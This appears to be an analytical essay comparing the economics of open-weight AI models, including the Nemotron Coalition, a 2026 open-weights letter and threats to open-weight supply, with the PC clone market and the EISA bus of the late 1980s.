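Compaq could pass IBM because Intel sold the 386 to everyone. AI developers can buy chips from NVIDIA, the largest supplier, but they still have to train a model, and American export rules limit what Chinese companies can buy. An open-weight developer that wants to take the lead has to pay for training at the most expensive stage, with nobody ahead to learn from.

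Running the copy is expensive too. IBM's start-up code, the BIOS, took up about eight kilobytes and fit on a cheap chip. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which at one byte each fill 1,100 gigabytes of memory, more than 130 million times as much as the BIOS. Most builders therefore rent computers from a company such as Fireworks instead of running the model themselves.

Once somebody has published a model's weights, though, the market looks much like the one for PC clones. Any company with enough computers can offer the same model, so hosts compete on price, and a builder that dislikes one host can move to another without changing its prompts.

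The developer has less to gain from this arrangement. Suppose training costs $200 million, and the developer earns a $1 profit on every million tokens it processes itself. It has to process 200 trillion tokens to recover the cost. If other hosts take three-quarters of the traffic and pay the developer nothing, customers have to use 800 trillion tokens in total before a newer model replaces this one. A model developer faces this problem with every release, whereas Phoenix could go on selling nearly the same BIOS.

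### Is there an EISA for AI models?

The closest counterpart to the EISA group is the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA announced in March 2026. Its eight other founding members included the French developer Mistral, the search company Perplexity and Cursor. NVIDIA (2026) said it would develop a base model with Mistral and train it on NVIDIA's own cloud computers, and the other members would contribute data, tests and expertise. Anyone would be able to build on the model.

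The coalition formed because of cost. An NVIDIA executive told SiliconANGLE (2026) that most organizations could not afford to build a leading model alone. The clone makers' problem in 1988 was adoption. Compaq could design a bus by itself, but the bus would be useless unless other companies adopted it.

Like EISA's founders, the coalition's members kept other options open. They still develop their own models, and Cursor still sells access to closed ones. But NVIDIA has more influence than any one of the nine EISA companies had, because it supplies the computers and the resulting models carry its brand. It also profits from every model that runs on its chips, whoever develops it. Similarly, Intel supported EISA in 1988 and would have sold more processors if EISA had succeeded.

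The coalition has also been slow to deliver. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA said the first Nemotron 4 model, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. EISA took about as long, roughly a year from the announcement to the first machines, but the requirements hardly changed in that time because customers in 1989 still had the same ISA cards. GPT-5.4 Pro, among the best public models in March 2026, scored about 158 on Epoch AI's index, and by November the record was 174. That increase is twice the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, so a shared model that matched the best of March would already be far behind.

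A shared model also needs replacing more often than a hardware bus, so the coalition has to keep gathering money and data for new versions, and its members have to keep agreeing on what they want. So far it has shown that competitors will cooperate on an open model, but builders do not yet have one they could use in place of Claude or GPT.

### Who signed the open-weights letter?

The largest show of support for open-weight models came on July 24, 2026, when NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter. More than 270 had signed by August 3, including Intel, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM. The signatories included companies from both sides of the 1988 dispute over the PC's bus, or their successors.

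Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the letter, argues that open weights increase competition, reduce costs and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but says defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. It recommends that policymakers expand access to computing, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. It also defends distillation as a normal technique and supports narrower legal measures against unlawful copying.

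Most signers would gain from cheap, plentiful models. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips to whoever runs models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Fireworks's business is hosting open-weight models. For builders such as Cognition and Replit, an alternative supplier lowers costs and improves their bargaining position with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain, because both companies mostly sell closed models. They signed over the weekend after the letter appeared, according to Axios. Both also publish some open-weight models, and signing did not commit them to anything further. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei's objections to open weights fit Anthropic's business of selling access to closed models, but commercial interest explains the signers' views at least as well, so it gives no reason to believe one side over the other.

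The letter produced a policy position but no shared product, and it does not oblige anyone to publish a model, pay for one or adopt a common design. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) describes it as an attempt to discourage the government from banning or limiting open weights. He thought it was reasonable to worry about this after officials had forced Fable 5 offline. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched three days after the letter with more than 25 other companies, also asked for research and favorable regulation. EISA also had a list of more than 50 supporters, but nine companies were writing its specification and preparing to sell machines.

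The policy campaign may have worked. Mozilla reports that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. That decision may have mattered more to builders than a joint product, since a ban would have taken away substitutes they already had.

### What could reduce the supply of open weights?

A builder can keep weights it has downloaded but depends on someone else for the next version. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Without that description, outsiders can adapt a model but cannot easily reproduce it.

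Companies that publish weights can stop doing so. Meta was for years the leading American supplier of open weights, and by Raschka's measure its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed models at release. In April 2026, however, Meta released Muse Spark only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model that Moonshot released twelve days later. If Meta had published the weights, it would have closed almost half of the average gap. Alibaba has also kept some of its stronger Qwen models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus. Companies can also resume publishing weights, and Mozilla says that a major American lab did so during the summer of 2026.

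Licenses can limit use without closing a model completely. Meta's Llama license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Moonshot's license for the original Kimi K2 allowed large commercial products to use the model but required them to display its name. Such terms hardly affect a small builder directly, but they could raise its costs if a developer charged the big hosts that run the model for everyone else.

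The Chinese government may become another obstacle. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. If officials approve those licenses quickly, foreign builders may notice little difference. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so delays or refusals would leave builders with American ones, which trailed the Chinese models by about three months.

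If new open-weight releases stopped, a builder's existing model would still work as well as before, but it would fall further behind closed models. A model that was four months behind would be 16 months behind a year later. At the rate Mozilla estimated, closed models could by then complete tasks more than seven times as long.
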